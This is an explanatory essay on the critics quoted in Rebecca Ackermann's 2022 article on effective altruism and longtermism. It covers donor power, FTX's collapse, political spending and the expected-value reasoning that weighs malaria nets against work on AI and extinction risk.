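# The critics in Rebecca Ackermann's 2022 article on effective altruism and longtermism, and the answers to them

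## What did the article say, and who speaks in it?

Effective altruism is a movement that began in the late 2000s and uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Its members hold that donors should look for the cause where their money achieves the most, even if that means passing over the local food bank or the hospital that treated a parent. Some practise "earning to give", which means choosing a highly paid career in order to donate much of the income.

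The standard example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets and hands them out in sub-Saharan Africa and other regions with a lot of malaria. *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, an essay in The New Atlantis, cites an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, that saving a life this way costs $5,500 on average. The essay gives the foundation's yearly income as $58 million, compared with $658 million for the American Cancer Society. Effective altruists attribute the gap to people in rich countries being more likely to know someone with cancer than someone with malaria.

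Part of the movement has since turned to a very different kind of cause. The main example is the danger that advanced AI might escape human control. This is an existential risk, meaning one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Concern about such risks goes together with longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, defines as the view that one of the key moral priorities of our time is to influence the long-term future for the better. He argues that future people count morally, that there could be very many of them, and that people alive now can make their lives better.

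To compare nets with AI research, effective altruists use expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A donor who spends $5.5 million on nets saves about 1,000 people. If the same money spent on AI safety had a one-in-a-billion chance (an invented figure) of preventing the loss of a trillion future lives, it would also save 1,000 people in expectation. If the chance were two in a billion, it would save 2,000, and AI safety would be the better choice by this measure. Field workers can count nets and malaria deaths, but nobody can observe whether the odds of a catastrophe were one in a billion or zero.

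On 17 October 2022, MIT Technology Review published Rebecca Ackermann's (2022) long critical article about this turn, *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more than the present*. According to the magazine, she is a writer and artist in San Francisco. Ackermann argues that the movement is "a conservative project" that concentrates decisions among a few people who share a technocratic outlook. She uses "conservative" to mean that the movement leaves the choice of what to fund with people who already have money and standing. The word doesn't refer to party, and she reports that Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire who was then one of the movement's two largest backers, gave mainly to Democrats.

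Ackermann opens with Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who ran in 2022 for the Democratic nomination in a new congressional district in Oregon. A political committee that Bankman-Fried had set up supported him with $11 million. Few locals knew Flynn, his platform stressed economic growth and pandemic preparedness, and he lost. The case suits her thesis because one distant donor had tried to supply a district with both a candidate and a set of priorities.

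Ackermann develops four objections: that a few rich donors hold too much power, that people alive now lose out, that reasoning about the far future is guesswork, and that the community is closed and homogeneous. She does not treat the movement's whole record as bad, and reports GiveWell's calculation that in 2021 it directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication, saving more than 36,000 lives, which comes to roughly $5,200 each. But she argues that accountability is much harder for causes such as AI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had by then spent $260 million on AI.

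### The voices

Ackermann draws on twelve named people and two unnamed Oregon voters who distrusted Flynn. When she writes that someone "says" something and cites no book, post or earlier interview, she presumably spoke to them herself. The table marks these cases as apparent interviews.

| Voice | Role | Objection or answer | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Callahan | Founder and editor of Inside Philanthropy | Praises the movement's rigour; doubts that its methods work in politics | Apparent interview |
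| Farhad Ebrahimi | Founder and president of the Chorus Foundation, a US climate funder | Donors should let communities set their own priorities | Apparent interview |
| Timnit Gebru | AI ethics researcher, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute | Work on artificial general intelligence is a strange choice while people starve | Apparent interview |
| Luke Kemp | Researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | A few funders select for ideas they already like | Apparent interview |
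| Vanessa Daniel | Founder and former director of Groundswell, a funder of reproductive justice work | Patient local organising changes politics; late, large donations do not | Apparent interview |
| Amia Srinivasan | Philosopher | The movement favours the "benevolent capitalist" over criticism of the system | Her 2015 review of MacAskill's first book |
| Émile P. Torres | Philosopher | Longtermists do not treat climate change as a core cause | Paraphrase of unnamed "critiques" |
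| Carla Zoe Cremer | Kemp's co-author | Research on existential risk rests on a minority outlook | Named for a joint paper, not quoted |
| Julia Wise | Community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell board member | The movement needs more kinds of people and is trying to reach them | Apparent interview |
| William MacAskill | Philosopher and co-founder of the movement | Opposing inequality must first prove to be the best use of effort; the calculations are "best guesses" | Interview of 2018, podcast of 2020, book of 2022 |
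| Sam Bankman-Fried | Founder of the crypto exchange FTX; received a 25-year prison sentence in 2024 | Long-term effects matter most; the Oregon defeat taught him something | Earlier interviews, 2022 |
| Daniel Eth | Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute | Future candidates should vote more often and spend more time locally | Post on the movement's forum, 2022 |

Wise is the only effective altruist whom Ackermann appears to have interviewed, and Wise speaks about diversity and about whether the community should enter politics at all. The answers on the power of donors and on reasoning about the far future rely on older statements made to other people. After Ebrahimi's objection, Ackermann constructs the reply herself, writing that effective altruists "would respond" that they must fund the most demonstrably transformative projects. She supports this with a four-year-old remark by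 MacAskill about inequality, which fits Srinivasan's 2015 complaint about capitalism better than Ebrahimi's about who gets to choose. MacAskill's "best guesses" also predate the paper by Kemp and Cremer. Ackermann does not say whether she asked MacAskill or Bankman-Fried for comment.

The critics don't all take the same position. Callahan calls the movement "an overdue, much-needed counterweight" to an elite philanthropy that he considers very inefficient, and his one sharp remark is about Bankman-Fried's political giving. Some of the harshest claims are Ackermann's own, with no outside source. She writes that longtermists see history as a march of progress, and that it may be too late to change the movement's character.

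### Who is a former insider?

Ackermann presents nobody as a former member of the movement. The closest is Kemp, whom she calls a longtermist "by some definitions". But she leaves out two of her critics' histories with the movement, which matter to readers because a person who has left a group has evidence that an outsider lacks and sometimes also has a grievance.

Torres is the clearest case of a insider who became a critic. In the Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, Torres writes as "a former longtermist" who had published a book defending the idea four years earlier. Torres also identified as an effective altruist for roughly the first decade of their career, and wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk that, by their account, later pushed them out. The climate objection that Ackermann credits to Torres came after their break with the movement.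 It opens *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), where Torres criticizes the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn for saying that climate change will not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario".

Whether Cremer was an insider depends on what counts as membership. In Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she writes that she always refused the label "effective altruist", though she admits to a few months of "a love affair" with the movement. In 2018, when she was a biology undergraduate, a senior member persuaded her to fly to Oxford and try out for Alameda, Bankman-Fried's new trading firm, where she was to earn money for the movement's causes. When she announced her paper with Kemp on the movement's forum in 2021, she described it as criticism by early-career researchers "within the community". She took part in the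 movement but never accepted its label, so "former insider" slightly overstates her involvement.

Kemp still worked on existential risk, a field that Cremer's Vox essay describes as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs", but he disagreed with its dominant school. He and Cremer call that school the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing) and strong longtermism. When they published, they said they agreed with parts of each. The other critics are outsiders, and none reports ever having belonged to effective altruism. Callahan, Ebrahimi and Daniel know philanthropy from the inside, and Gebru knows AI research.

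### Two definitions of longtermism

Kemp can be a longtermist "by some definitions" because the word has several, and Ackermann and MacAskill use different ones. Ackermann defines longtermism as the belief that "unlikely but existential threats", such as an AI revolt or biological warfare, are humanity's most pressing problems. MacAskill defines it as the view that the long-term future is *a* key priority, without listing threats or estimating how likely they are. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said he was defending this weaker view rather than strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in at least some major decisions today.

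Much of the argument depends on the definition of longtermism. If longtermists by definition rank existential threats above everything else, then they rank them above malaria, and the charge that they neglect living people needs no further proof. Under MacAskill's definition, the charge needs evidence from budgets or an argument that his weaker view leads to the stronger one. The word "unlikely" also matters, because anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe fairly probable within a few decades has reason to work against it for the sake of people now alive, without any theory about future generations. Someone can also accept everything in MacAskill's definition and spend a career on climate change.

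Ackermann had grounds for her definition of longtermism, though. Bankman-Fried, who was donating very large sums at the time, said in 2022 that "the things that matter most are the things that have long-term impact", which is close to strong longtermism. Her definition describes his beliefs better than MacAskill's does. But she also applies it to MacAskill's book, so an objection to Bankman-Fried's priorities looks like a refutation of MacAskill's more modest claim.

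### The annotated reply, and two errors

One user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, annotated the article's text and figures and counted 13 false and 24 misleading claims. The same person thanked Ackermann for her effort, invited corrections, and judged that she had written in good faith. The count deserves some caution because nearly two-thirds of the claims are labelled "misleading", and whether a true sentence misleads depends on what the reader takes from it. Another forum user objected that the reply played MacAskill down as a single prominent member, when he had helped found the movement and had written the main books introducing both effective altruism and longtermism. Another suggested adding that Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, but this would rebut a claim about party politics that Ackermann never made.

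The article does contain some errors. Ackermann calls MacAskill "a Cambridge philosopher", though nothing else in the article depends on this. He was an associate professor at Oxford. Cremer, then a student there, spent an hour in his office in 2022 arguing for reforms.

The other error is about money. Ackermann writes that, by an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, donors committed $46 billion to the movement's causes from 2015 to 2021, and that donations grew by about 20% a year. The figure in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) is the wealth that donors were expected to give away in the future, but most readers of the article will think the movement received some $46 billion in those years. Actual giving was about $420 million a year, and this was the sum growing by roughly 21% a year. Even at $420 million a year for all seven years, the total would be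 under $3 billion. The estimate's author also called the numbers "extremely rough", said they were mostly off the top of his head, and thought the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion.

The correct reading of the $46 billion supports Ackermann's argument better than her own reading does. 80,000 Hours attributed $22.5 billion of it to Moskovitz, assuming he would give away 90% of his fortune, and $16.5 billion to Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX. Together they made up about 85% of everything the movement expected to spend. 80,000 Hours also warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash. Less than a month after Ackermann's article appeared, FTX filed for bankruptcy.

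## Should a few wealthy donors decide where the money goes?

Ackermann objected to the concentration of the movement's money before the public knew of any fraud at FTX. She wrote that earning to give raises the question of why wealthy people should decide where funds go in a very unequal world. She thought the question more pressing if they had extracted their wealth from employees or the public, "as may be the case with some crypto executives".

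A reader can accept some parts of this objection and reject others. For example, Ebrahimi's view that great fortunes come at other people's expense is separate from his view that donors should not choose on behalf of the communities they want to help.

### Giving away the choice as well as the money

Ebrahimi is a rich donor himself. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he explains that his father succeeded in desktop publishing in the 1980s and put shares in his son's name before the boy was a teenager. By Ebrahimi's mid-twenties, the shares were worth well over $50 million. He believes that his father deserved to be paid for his work but that nobody should accumulate so much, because nobody gets that rich without "benefiting from a system that keeps other people poor".

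Ebrahimi told Ackermann that people who earn to give want economic power because they trust themselves to use it well. Ebrahimi calls this attitude "benevolent dictator" and would rather donors helped communities build their own economic power.

His Chorus Foundation tried to do that. An American foundation usually invests its endowment and gives away about 5% a year, so it can last forever. Chorus spent its whole endowment over ten years, and he confirmed in the *Chorus Foundation Retrospective* (Mize-Fox and Ebrahimi, 2023) that 2023 was its last year. It worked in four places, which Giving Compass lists as Alaska, eastern Kentucky, Buffalo in New York and Richmond in California. Anchor organisations there received funding commitments of eight to ten years and could spend the money as they saw fit.

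Chorus also paid for land, community loan funds and endowments that the groups would own. Land or an endowment keeps producing income, whereas a group that has spent an ordinary grant must go back to its donors. In a second essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Ebrahimi and the organiser Ash-Lee Woodard Henderson admit that this was not part of Chorus's original reasoning. They add that a rich person who gives everything away out of conviction is not necessarily being strategic.

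Commenters on the movement's forum replied that every donor decides where their money goes. Chorus chose climate change first and community power later, and it funded groups in one of the richest countries in the world. One commenter thought that only cash transfers let recipients set their own priorities, and that even then somebody has to pick the recipients. In his first book, MacAskill endorsed GiveDirectly, a charity that gives unconditional cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda.

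The commenters are right that Ebrahimi himself made the largest decision, which was who would get the money. But he then gave up most of the later decisions, which a donor who pays for mosquito nets doesn't do. The tradeoff is that $50 million spent on nets would save about 9,000 people, at GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 a life, and neither essay gives a comparable figure for Chorus. Ebrahimi values self-determination for its own sake, though, and someone who shares that view will not accept lives saved per dollar as the only measure.

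### Does the movement leave the system alone?

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, Srinivasan notes that the word "oppression" appears once in the book. She writes that MacAskill does not address the deep sources of misery, such as debt, imperialism, international finance and the exploitation of labour. Ackermann quotes her phrase "benevolent capitalist" as a criticism, but it comes from a passage in which Srinivasan concedes that effective altruists have no principled reason to hold the benevolent capitalist's worldview. She says they want whatever does the most good, which could be an anti-capitalist revolution, and points out that Engels worked at a mill in Manchester to support Marx.

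Srinivasan objects mainly to the method. MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He put the historical odds of such a student entering Parliament at one in thirty, estimated the resources that an average MP controls, and calculated an expected value of £8 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone would do this sum for a would-be revolutionary, who hopes for a society that nobody can yet recognise. This way of calculating favours conventional aims, even though effective altruism in principle allows radical ones. She concluded that the movement had so far been conservative, the same word Ackermann used seven years later.

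Srinivasan also goes through the calculation behind earning to give. MacAskill estimated that a doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives in a 40-year career, but that a replacement would have saved most of them anyway. A financier who gives $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation for 40 years gives $2 million. MacAskill assumed at the time that saving a life cost $3,400, so this would save around 580 people. He first applied the same replacement argument to the harm that banks do, since another banker would do it anyway. He later moved away from that argument, partly because a new recruit probably does increase the number of bankers. By 2015, 80,000 Hours was steering people towards quantitative trading, consulting and technology start-ups instead.

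Ackermann cites MacAskill's 2018 demand for an argument that opposing inequality is the best thing to do, but MacAskill has also directly answered the criticism about systemic change. In The Politic's *An Interview with William MacAskill*, he called it a misunderstanding and pointed to Open Philanthropy's grants for immigration reform, criminal justice reform and macroeconomic policy, and to a voting reform grant he had recommended himself.

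These examples show that the movement pays for more than nets and pills. But Srinivasan had already mentioned its work on immigration. Her complaint was about the economic system that makes some people rich enough to be philanthropists, and the examples don't answer it. They don't answer Ebrahimi's objection either, because a billionaire who pays for voting reform still chooses what to fund.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a more general answer in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023). He argues that effective altruists should work for systemic change if the total evidence suggests it is a better bet than the alternatives, and that otherwise the critics have no grounds for preferring it. He also denies that the movement counts only what is easy to count, pointing out that it already funds speculative work to prevent human extinction.

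Crary, a philosopher, rejects this kind of reply in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She thinks nobody can recognise structural injustice from a detached, impartial standpoint, because recognising it takes knowledge of how particular groups came to suffer. Chappell, responding to an earlier essay by Crary and two co-authors, asked why the harms of racism should be impossible to estimate if the harm of extinction is not. He seems right on that narrow point, because a rough estimate is possible in both cases. But the rougher the estimate, the more it depends on the assumptions of whoever makes it, and a few donors pay for most of the people who make these estimates.

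Chappell also defends billionaire philanthropy directly, arguing that since billionaires exist, everyone should prefer that they spend their money on helping people effectively. He says a person can hold this view and still campaign for an economy without billionaires. In his view, critics who think private giving always does harm should tell billionaires to donate to the US Treasury instead, but he doubts that many of these critics believe this would do more good. He adds that if the fortunes are illegitimate, their owners may have even less right to follow personal whims and more reason to give as well as possible.

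Ebrahimi could agree with nearly all of this. He wants rich people to give, but he objects to their keeping control over where the money goes. Kemp complains that dependence on a few billionaires distorts the movement's organisations and culture, a question Chappell expressly leaves aside.

The philosopher David Thorstad suggests in *Billionaire philanthropy* (2024) that philanthropists find it difficult to criticise the systems that create and sustain them. Chappell replied in the comments that he had yet to see a critic propose specific policies and give evidence for them. That reply applies to Srinivasan's list of evils, because she names causes without saying what a donor could do about them. But Thorstad's worry would remain even if critics made good proposals, because donors who owe their fortunes to the present system might dismiss them. Another commenter on Thorstad's post thought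 it unfair to demand rigorous arguments from outsiders when donors keep much of the relevant information to themselves.

### The Oregon race and later elections

Ackermann uses Carrick Flynn's campaign as her test case for donor power. The money came from Protect Our Future, Bankman-Fried's super PAC. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidate. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* lists $10.45 million in support of Flynn and $936,000 against other candidates. The total of $11.4 million was a record for one PAC backing a candidate in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022). It was almost half of what Protect Our Future spent in the 2022 elections.

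It also financed a second PAC, Justice Unites Us, whose stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics. The PAC spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white, and reporting rules let it withhold the donor's name until after the primary. Flynn conceded on election night. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) reported early returns of 41% for Salinas, a state representative, and 19% for Flynn.

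Callahan, who praised the movement's charitable giving, concluded that politics has "no easy metric" of the kind effective altruists use in charity. Daniel believes that patient organising led by Black women and other communities tipped the 2020 presidential election. Ackermann gives no data for this claim, but a Democratic organiser from Flynn's district described something similar on the movement's forum. She wrote that viewers could see three Flynn advertisements in an hour of television, yet voters still asked her what he had actually done.

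Ackermann says that Eth was surprised when such an "unusually selfless and intelligent" candidate lost. In his post, Eth mentions these qualities only to say that they mattered little to most voters. He had underestimated the damage from the connection with crypto. He noted that Bankman-Fried had also put roughly $1 million to $2 million behind each of several other candidates, all with more political experience than Flynn. Several of them had won their primaries or looked likely to. Opponents called them tools of crypto too, with little success. Eth concluded that local roots mattered more than the size of the donation.

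This evidence supports Daniel on the value of local ties, but it doesn't show whether big donations work, because experienced candidates might have won without them. Eth remained very optimistic, guessing that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to a community and learned to speak to voters.

A closer test came in 2026, when Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, ran for Congress in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety requirements for developers of the most advanced AI, and a forum user wrote a post titled *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. Unlike Flynn, he held local office and had a legislative record, but he still lost the Democratic primary in June, with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39.1%. According to AInauten's news report *The $27 million AI proxy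 war over Alex Bores* (2026), PACs linked to the AI company Anthropic spent $19.26 million for him, and Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from OpenAI's president and from venture capitalists, spent $8.15 million against him. The same report notes that his popularity had grown after Leading the Future attacked him, so outside money may have backfired on both sides.

Nationally, donors who want stricter rules for AI outspent the industry's side. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million from AI-safety and populist PACs by early November, against $27.9 million from industry-friendly ones. All 11 candidates the populist groups opposed lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost.

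Such tallies can mislead. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs won all the safe races, but most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to losers. The totals also mix effective altruists with other people who worry about AI, and Gage's larger figure includes populists who may share few of the movement's other views. The donors with the clearest ties to the movement backed Flynn and Bores, who both lost despite a large advantage in outside money.

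### FTX and the donors who remain

The Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's vehicle for longtermist grants, collapsed with FTX. Its whole team, including MacAskill, resigned in November 2022 and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Crary lists $14 million that it had committed to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $7 million in fellowships, prizes and similar grants at bodies connected with MacAskill. Some grantees lost promised funding and also had to return money they had received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate nearly $27 million. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy for taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers.

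Critics used Bankman-Fried's case against both the donor and his philosophy. Leiter Reports (2022), a philosophy blog, quoted a writer who saw in him the pretension of a "people's billionaire". In the week of Bankman-Fried's sentencing in 2024, Leif Wenar wrote in Wired that his "ruinous philosophy" belonged on trial too. Wenar's article is one of two attacks on the movement that Schliesser (2024) mentions in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*.

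The argument against depending on one donor is the stronger of the two. Grantees had planned around a fortune that came largely from the value of one young company. Whether they worked on AI or malaria, they would have lost their funding even if the company had gone bankrupt without fraud.

It is less clear what FTX shows about the ideas. MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate, to earn to give in 2012, so the idea helped shape his career. But Chappell defends earning to give only in morally permissible careers, and fraud is not one. One criminal is also weak evidence about the many people who have earned to give honestly. FTX is a stronger objection to MacAskill's view in the early 2010s, when he had argued that the harm a banker does hardly counts if someone else would do it anyway. That argument doesn't excuse theft, but it may lead people to look less closely at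 where money comes from. FTX's customers did pay for Bankman-Fried's fortune, but a fraud can't prove Ebrahimi's claim, which was about lawful fortunes.

FTX's collapse made the movement's funding more concentrated. Without FTX's $16.5 billion, Moskovitz's share of the funding in the 80,000 Hours estimate of 2021 rises from about half to about three-quarters. This is only a rough guide to the present, because the estimate was loose and fortunes have changed since. Chappell notes that Open Philanthropy alone gave $350 million to GiveWell in 2022, so the malaria charities depend on the same couple as the longtermists do. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been seeking other donors.

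Grantees can lose this money without any fraud or crash. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, had stopped funding some areas of animal welfare by 2024, and the commenter under Thorstad's post criticised it for giving little explanation. Anthropic staff, some of whom already have ties to the movement, could become new donors. However, much of their wealth is presumably in the company's shares, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its early investors. A fall in Anthropic's value would therefore reduce the wealth of old and new donors at the same time.

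## Does the far-future argument neglect people alive now, and can its numbers be trusted?

Whoever supplies the money, someone has to choose between helping people alive now and helping people who may live later. Ackermann objects that longtermists neglect the living, and that they do so based on guesswork. Both objections concern the same expected-value calculation, and her article gives enough figures to work through it.

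Ackermann reports that the $187 million GiveWell directed to malaria in 2021 saved about 36,000 lives. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022 that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive today, which he considers a low estimate. With 8 billion people alive today, that means 8 trillion future people, and 36,000 divided by 8 trillion is 4.5 in a billion. Measured by expected lives saved, $187 million spent on preventing extinction would therefore do as much good as the malaria money if it lowered the probability of extinction by 4.5 in a billion.

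Nobody can measure so small a change, so the result depends on a donor's guess. If $187 million lowers the risk by one in a million, it saves an expected 8 million lives, more than 200 times as many as the malaria money. If it lowers the risk by one in a trillion, it saves an expected eight lives. The spending could also raise the risk, for instance by helping a company build a dangerous technology sooner, and then the same multiplication would turn a tiny increase in risk into an enormous expected loss.

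The sum is also very simplified. It assumes that the 8 trillion people will exist if humanity avoids this one danger, although a later catastrophe could still wipe humanity out first. It assumes that their lives will be worth living, and it ignores whatever the 36,000 survivors of malaria and their descendants go on to do. It also treats a person who never comes to exist as a loss equal to a child who dies, which many people reject. The threshold depends heavily on whose lives count:

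| Whose lives count | Number of people | Cut in extinction risk that matches 36,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8 billion | 4.5 in a million |
| 1,000 future people for each living person | 8 trillion | 4.5 in a billion |
| A million future people for each living person | 8 quadrillion | 4.5 in a trillion |

MacAskill thinks the last row possible too, if civilisation outlasts the typical mammal by a wide margin.

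### Gebru's objections

Gebru told Ackermann that trying to "calculate the single best thing to do in the world" resembles a mistake that machine learning researchers warn against. Ackermann explains that engineers get a biased model when they train it on data from too few sources without examining the data closely. Likewise, she writes, a donor with a narrow definition of success will favour charities that fit it over those with slower or more complicated strategies.

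This criticism applies more to GiveWell's work than to longtermism. GiveWell has data on deaths and infections, and a critic can reasonably ask what they leave out. There is no data set on human extinction, so longtermists' numbers come from the judgement of a fairly small group of people. Gebru's worry about narrow perspectives is more serious for those numbers, and Cremer and Kemp raise a similar one about the field's risk estimates.

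Gebru also questions motives. She finds it "very strange" that a search for the most good should lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. She thinks people who choose it want to justify not thinking about "real people, the real world, and current structural issues". Ackermann adds that the movement's list of threats matches the research interests of many early members. That is a good reason for suspicion, since people are less critical of arguments for doing what they already wanted to do, but such arguments can still be correct.

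Six weeks after Ackermann's article, Gebru made a more serious accusation in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She argued that people who feared AGI had funded the companies trying to build it. OpenAI's founders, including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, had committed $1 billion in 2015 to making AGI that would benefit everyone. Five years later, its language model GPT-3 set off a race to build larger models, which could produce hateful text and disinformation in bulk. Anthropic had raised $704 million, by her account mostly from effective altruist billionaires such as Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Gebru says Google fired her and Margaret Mitchell over a 2021 paper about the dangers of this race.

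Gebru's evidence for the movement's link to OpenAI is weak. Musk and Thiel had spoken at the movement's conferences, and Musk had called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, but neither fact shows that the movement funded OpenAI. Her evidence for a link to Anthropic is stronger. A commenter on the movement's forum thought Gebru had shown real harm to marginalised communities but was wrong that investors had co-opted safety research. The commenter suggested that effective altruists could best refute her by working on the harms she listed.

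The Wired argument is a stronger objection to longtermism than the remark about motives, because even someone who cares only about the far future has to take it seriously. If money meant for safety sped up the race, it may have increased the risk of extinction, and the calculation would then count against that spending.

Gebru later approached Torres about writing a paper together. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the ambition to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's online discussion *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they described it as shorthand, adopted because the same people kept appearing in several of the movements and spelling out every connection had become unmanageable. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL”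 Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative.

An idea's origins may explain who finds it attractive, but they can't settle whether advanced AI could kill people. Gebru and Torres also recommend that researchers stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols suited to those tasks. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe could agree to that without accepting any of their claims about eugenics.

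### Climate change

Torres complains that climate change is not a core longtermist cause, even though it threatens millions of lives, because it probably won't kill everyone. If we count 8 trillion future people, a disaster certain to kill 10 million people matters about as much as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Ackermann reports that MacAskill's book treats climate change as a serious worry for people alive today, but as an existential threat only in an "extreme" form where agriculture fails.

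Torres's complaint would stand even if MacAskill is right about the science, because they disagree about how much the deaths of millions should weigh against a small chance of losing everything. A person can also care about future generations without ranking that small chance above those deaths. Kemp told Ackermann that longtermists had hijacked the concept from legal and economic scholars of the 1960s to 1980s, who were concerned with fairness between generations and with the environment. Climate change would be an obvious priority for those scholars.

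Effective altruists usually give a second reason for ranking climate change lower, which doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Governments and other donors already spend a great deal on it, so an extra dollar achieves less. Effective altruists still give some money to it. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that climate change received about 5% of the money that effective giving organisations moved in 2025, or about 20% excluding the two largest organisations, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell.

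### Deworming and the quality of near-term estimates

Estimates about people alive now can also be unreliable. Ackermann's example is deworming, which means giving cheap drugs against parasitic worms to all the children in an area without testing each child. A 2004 study helped make it one of GiveWell's top causes, but some researchers claimed to have debunked the study and others could not replicate its results. GiveWell's case for deworming rests mainly on children earning more and living better as adults, though Ackermann writes as if the dispute were about saving huge numbers of lives.

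She also doesn't mention that in 2022 GiveWell took four deworming programmes off its list of top charities. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell was less certain about deworming than about the charities it kept. In a statement published by Evidence Action, which runs one of the programmes, a GiveWell officer said that GiveWell's opinion of deworming's cost-effectiveness had not changed. *Red-Teaming GiveWell's Recommendation of Mass Deworming*, by Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues for the evaluator SoGive, put deworming at 6 to 10 times the value of cash transfers, below GiveWell's 12 to 19. They thought some dewormed children might earn more as adults at the expense of other workers.

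GiveWell has since stopped considering deworming a high priority, and it lacks high confidence that continuing the programmes is cost-effective (GiveWell, 2025). One reason is the programmes' success. In Kenya, the share of children with soil-transmitted worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to about 6% a decade later. GiveWell had assumed in its model that without its funding infections would be as common as before the programmes began, which probably made further treatment look more cost-effective than it was. GiveWell is ending its support in Kenya and Pakistan and continuing it in four Nigerian states.

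GiveWell also reviewed about $10 million of its grants in India, where Evidence Action helps the government run a national deworming day. Official figures showed coverage rising from about 55% of children to 80% in three years. At face value, those figures implied that the grants were 25 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark. But coverage might have risen anyway, nobody had paid for a survey at the start, and two sets of surveys disagreed about how far worm infections had fallen. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) gives a best guess of 8 times the benchmark, with a pessimistic estimate of 2 times and an optimistic one of 16.

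That is a wide range for a programme in which people can count pills and worms. Still, GiveWell could compare its estimate with surveys, see that they conflicted, and move its money. Donors who disagree about the odds of extinction by a factor of a million have no comparable way to find out whose estimate is closer.

### The longtermists' answers

MacAskill has called the movement's calculations "best guesses". This is honest, but it doesn't help a donor whose choice between malaria nets and AI depends on the guess. His modest version of longtermism is a better answer. He told 80,000 Hours that society perhaps spends 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding the long-term future, and that he would be very happy with 1%. A society could do that and still spend nearly everything on people alive now. A foundation with a fixed budget has a harder choice, because any money it gives to AI is no longer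 available for malaria.

Chappell defends the principle. He assumes most of his readers already accept that a child dying of malaria far away matters as much as one nearby, and he sees no reason to treat distance in time differently. MacAskill makes the same point with a hiker who drops glass on a trail. The hiker should pick it up even if the person it would cut hasn't been born yet.

The glass would hurt somebody who is going to exist, whereas extinction would prevent people from existing. Chappell regards this as the more serious difficulty. He replies that good lives add value to the world, so a future full of them is better than a lifeless world. He recommends a moderate view that gives extra weight to people who already exist. If each future person counted for a hundredth of a living one, the threshold in the calculation would rise from 4.5 in a billion to roughly 4 in ten million,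 which is still tiny. He adds that even people who see no value in creating happy lives should worry about futures that contain immense suffering.

These are good arguments for caring about the far future, but they don't show that the numbers can be trusted. Chappell says that many effective altruists support work on existential risk because almost any reasonable assignment of values makes it look extremely worthwhile. That holds only if the work reduces the risk by more than some minimum, and Gebru's Wired essay gives a reason to doubt that it reduces the risk at all. Chappell leaves open what longtermists should do in practice, so a reader can accept his whole defence and still reject large grants for AI.

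Another answer does not depend on future people, because an early extinction would kill everyone now alive. MacAskill thinks extinction "within our lifetimes" is possible. Chappell cites Shulman and Thornley, who argue that reducing catastrophic risks is probably cost-effective even if only living people count. By the first row of the table, $187 million would have to lower the risk by 4.5 in a million. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction at 5%. If that were right, the $187 million would have to remove about one part in 11,000 of that risk.

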